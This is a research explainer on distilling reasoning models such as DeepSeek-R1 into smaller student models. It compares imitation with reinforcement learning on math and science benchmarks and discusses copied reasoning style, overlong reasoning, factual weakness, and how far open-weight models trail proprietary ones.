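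A student model still learns to predict its teacher's next token, as in 2023, but most of those tokens are now part of the teacher's reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a student of R1. The student had to find the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. It first found 5624, which has this property but is not the largest. It then wrote "But wait", which would be a mannerism in a chat reply, and went on to check larger numbers until it reached the correct answer, 5694.

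Developers can also filter mathematical examples, because a program can compare each final answer with the known one. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) collected eight traces per problem from their teacher model and trained on up to four that reached the correct answer. Nobody could have filtered the ShareGPT conversations this way, since most had no answer key.

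### How much of the gap the students closed

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open "student" models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did not apply reinforcement learning to them. DeepSeek published the students' scores without those of the untuned models, but Hu, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one student. They also trained their own student from that model, using only 920 examples.

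Three of the tests appear in both papers. AIME is an American high-school mathematics exam with 30 problems a year, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Test | Untuned Qwen2.5-32B | Student, 920 examples | Student, 800,000 examples | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap closed, 920 | Gap closed, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
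| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 61.2% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 70% | 89% |
| MATH-500 | 70.1% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 87% | 89% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 69% | 74% |

Broad imitation had closed none of the gap to ChatGPT on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

The shares are approximate because the two groups used different test settings, and an untuned model can lose points for its answer format. But format cannot explain most of the AIME result. If better prompting had raised the untuned model's score to 30%, DeepSeek's student would still have closed 86% of the gap. The MATH-500 share is more sensitive to the untuned score and would fall from 89% to 76% if that score were 85%.

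The models are also unlikely to have simply memorised the problems. The 2025 AIME was held after Qwen2.5 was released, so the untuned model could not have been trained on it. The untuned model scored 8.3% on that exam, the 920-example student 50.0%, and R1 about 75%, so the student closed roughly 63% of the gap between the untuned model and R1.

Other things besides the traces had also changed since 2023. Qwen2.5-32B was a far stronger base model than LLaMA-13B. The 920-example student was also trained only on older AIME problems, which made it a case of targeted imitation, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found targeted imitation far more feasible than broad imitation. Targeting explains the gain on GPQA less well, because those questions are about science.

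The amount of data explains little. The student's answers on the 2024 exam averaged 14,000 tokens. If R1's traces for the 920 problems were about that long, the training set contained about 13 million tokens, less than a tenth as many as the Berkeley group's largest set.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Hu, Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether a small model learns more by copying a reasoning model or by practising with rewards. They collected the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and one R1 solution to each. They kept the wrong solutions, about 15% of the total, so strict filtering was not essential to the result. After five passes through this data, their student competed with three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning:

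| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation student | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| Untuned | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% |

HMMT is another high-school competition, with 30 problems. On exams this short, the student's lead over its nearest rival is only three to five problems, but the student also led on MATH-500 and GPQA.

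DeepSeek had made a similar comparison with the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% after training on R1's outputs.

Neither result shows that imitation can replace reinforcement learning. R1's solutions came from a very large reinforcement-learning run on a much larger model, and the student models benefited from that run without repeating it. DeepSeek concluded that advancing beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

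### Whether the telltale words do the work

The student clearly copied R1's manner. It often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the untuned model and the models trained by reinforcement learning rarely used. To see how much these words mattered, Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented the student from producing them:

| Test | Untuned | Student | Student, words banned | Share of the gain kept |
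|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 61.2% | 50.3% | 75% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 52.9% | 38.0% | 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.9% | 34.6% | 26.4% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 84% |
| MATH-500 | 70.1% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 91% |

(The paper gives the student's AIME 2025 score as 50.0% in one place and 52.9% in another.)

The student kept most of its gain even when words such as "but" were banned. It also found ways around the ban, sometimes switching to Chinese to write "but wait a moment", so it had learned something more general than a set of English words. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, still found changes of approach and self-checks in its answers, though 30% to 50% fewer. The student may have lost accuracy because it checked its work less, or just because it is hard to write clearly without the banned words.

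Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, changed the style of the training examples instead. Their teacher model wrote its solutions in a mixture of four unusual styles, which had little effect on its own accuracy. On mathematics tests, student models trained on these solutions mostly scored about 6% to 12% lower than those trained on ordinary ones. The students' scores therefore depended on how the solutions were written as well as on whether the answers were right.

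But two of the four styles changed more than the wording. One inserted an irrelevant problem and the other began with a wrong approach, and these two lowered most students' scores the most. So the experiment shows more about the order and relevance of the steps than about vocabulary. The fall of 6% to 12% is also relative to the whole score, which includes what the students could do before training, so the loss may have been a larger share of what they gained from training.

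Ngo and Chattopadhyay took the idea from a 2025 experiment by Lippmann and Yang, who trained student models on artificial traces with a uniform structure. According to their summary, these students did better than those trained on a stronger model's original reasoning. Lippmann and Yang concluded that students improve largely by copying style. If so, copying style can improve a model's answers, which is nearly the opposite of the 2023 complaint. The style of a trace includes habits that help solve the problem, such as testing a result before accepting it, whereas the layout and tone of a chat reply can change without affecting its claims.

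### Long reasoning that serves no purpose

Student models can also copy this habit when it doesn't help. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba and two universities, 2025) includes examples of small students that reasoned at length and never answered. One student, asked to translate a Chinese greeting, proposed a good translation and then repeatedly expressed doubts about it. Another repeated the same phrase about a probability problem until it ran out of space.

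*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more systematically. The first Chinese phrase refers to someone who copied the way people in Handan walked and forgot their own way of walking, and the second refers to a student who surpasses the teacher. The study compared 14 models: R1, DeepSeek's V3, the six DeepSeek students, and versions of the students' base models fine-tuned as ordinary assistants. Each model answered 448 reasoning problems for which earlier experiments had measured people's reaction times.

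A model that allocates its effort sensibly should write more on problems that take people longer. The correlation between reasoning length and human reaction time averaged 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary assistants and only 0.34 for the students. Imitation had made the students worse at matching effort to difficulty than they had been before. Hu, Peng and colleagues concluded that the students had copied the length of R1's reasoning without its purpose, and that they lengthened their answers by a factor of about 2.4 however hard the problem was.

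The correlations support a narrower conclusion, because they measure only how a model distributes its effort, and a model can waste effort and still be right. The students answered 90.0% of the problems correctly on average, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary assistants and 97.2% for R1, so they closed 37% of the gap between the assistants and R1.

The constant factor is also doubtful, because Hu, Peng and colleagues fitted it to each model's average length and accuracy. The student trained on 920 examples wrote 7 times as much as its base model on MATH-500 but 17 times as much on the harder HMMT problems. That student did at least write more on the harder problems.

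In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), student models trained on medical reasoning answered more exam questions correctly, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. But a model judge found more errors in their reasoning. In one audit of 500 questions, the share of faulty steps rose from 31.5% to 37.9%. A more confident tone might have affected the judge's ratings, but most of the increase remained when the judge was instructed to ignore tone. A reader who trusts such a model because its reasoning looks thorough could therefore be misled even when the final answer is right.

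### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A higher score can mean that a student solves new kinds of problem, or that it more reliably solves those its base model solved only occasionally. Kim and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

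1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A model that fails all 256 attempts probably can't solve the problem.

They compared an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek's student and a second student trained only on problems that the untuned model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. This restriction was meant to teach the second student ways of reasoning but no new knowledge. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68% on a single attempt, but its advantage disappeared with many attempts. It never solved seven of the 18 problems that the untuned model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, while DeepSeek's student never solved two of them. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 56.7% for the untuned model.

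Kim and colleagues inferred that copying ways of reasoning makes a model more reliable, and that only new knowledge widens the range of problems it can solve. The first inference fits OpenAI's old view that fine-tuning "unlocks" what a model can already do. The second is less certain because the researchers did not measure knowledge. DeepSeek's student model also had a different teacher and at least 25 times as many examples, and its advantage on AIME 2025 was four problems out of 30.

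Even the first kind of gain is more than a change in style. The untuned Qwen2.5-32B solved 46.9% of AIME 2024 with eight attempts at each problem, while the 920-example student solved 61.2% with one. A user who cannot tell which of eight attempts is right would find the student much more capable.

### Facts are harder to copy than reasoning

The smaller students improved much more on mathematics than on questions that also require knowledge. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general assistant. Claude scored higher on GPQA Diamond, with 65.0% to the student's 49.1%. The students' GPQA scores rose with the size of the base model, from 33.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65.2% at 70 billion.

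The problems that Hu, Peng and colleagues used show a similar division:

| Type of problem | Ordinary assistants | Students | R1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 83.9% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 78% |
| Relations, such as who is taller than whom | 78.7% | 87.2% | 94.2% | 55% |
| Everyday judgements about causes | 64.8% | 67.1% | 88.9% | 10% |

The smallest student model accounts for the whole gain in the last row. The other five did not improve on average on everyday judgements, which depend on knowing how the world works and can't be made by following a formal procedure.

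One would expect this if traces mainly teach a procedure. A student model can check a multiplication by redoing it, but thinking longer about a half-remembered birth year gives it no new information. The most direct recent evidence on factual errors still comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues found in 2026 that models made up more in biographies after training on claims they did not already know. A long trace from a stronger teacher may contain many such claims. The Berkeley group's warning about knowledge has therefore held up better than its doubts about imitation in general.

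### How far open models trail in December 2026

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now a few months behind the best public proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the strongest systems is probably greater.

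Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may measure the lag more accurately.

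None of these figures measures what imitation contributed. Open developers have also built much larger base models and used reinforcement learning themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of copying. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models use software tools when a step is optional. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 made the same choice as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6% of cases, slightly more often than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (81.0%). But DeepSeek-R1, which came out before Sonnet 4.5 and so could not have learned from it, made the same choice in 78.3% of cases.
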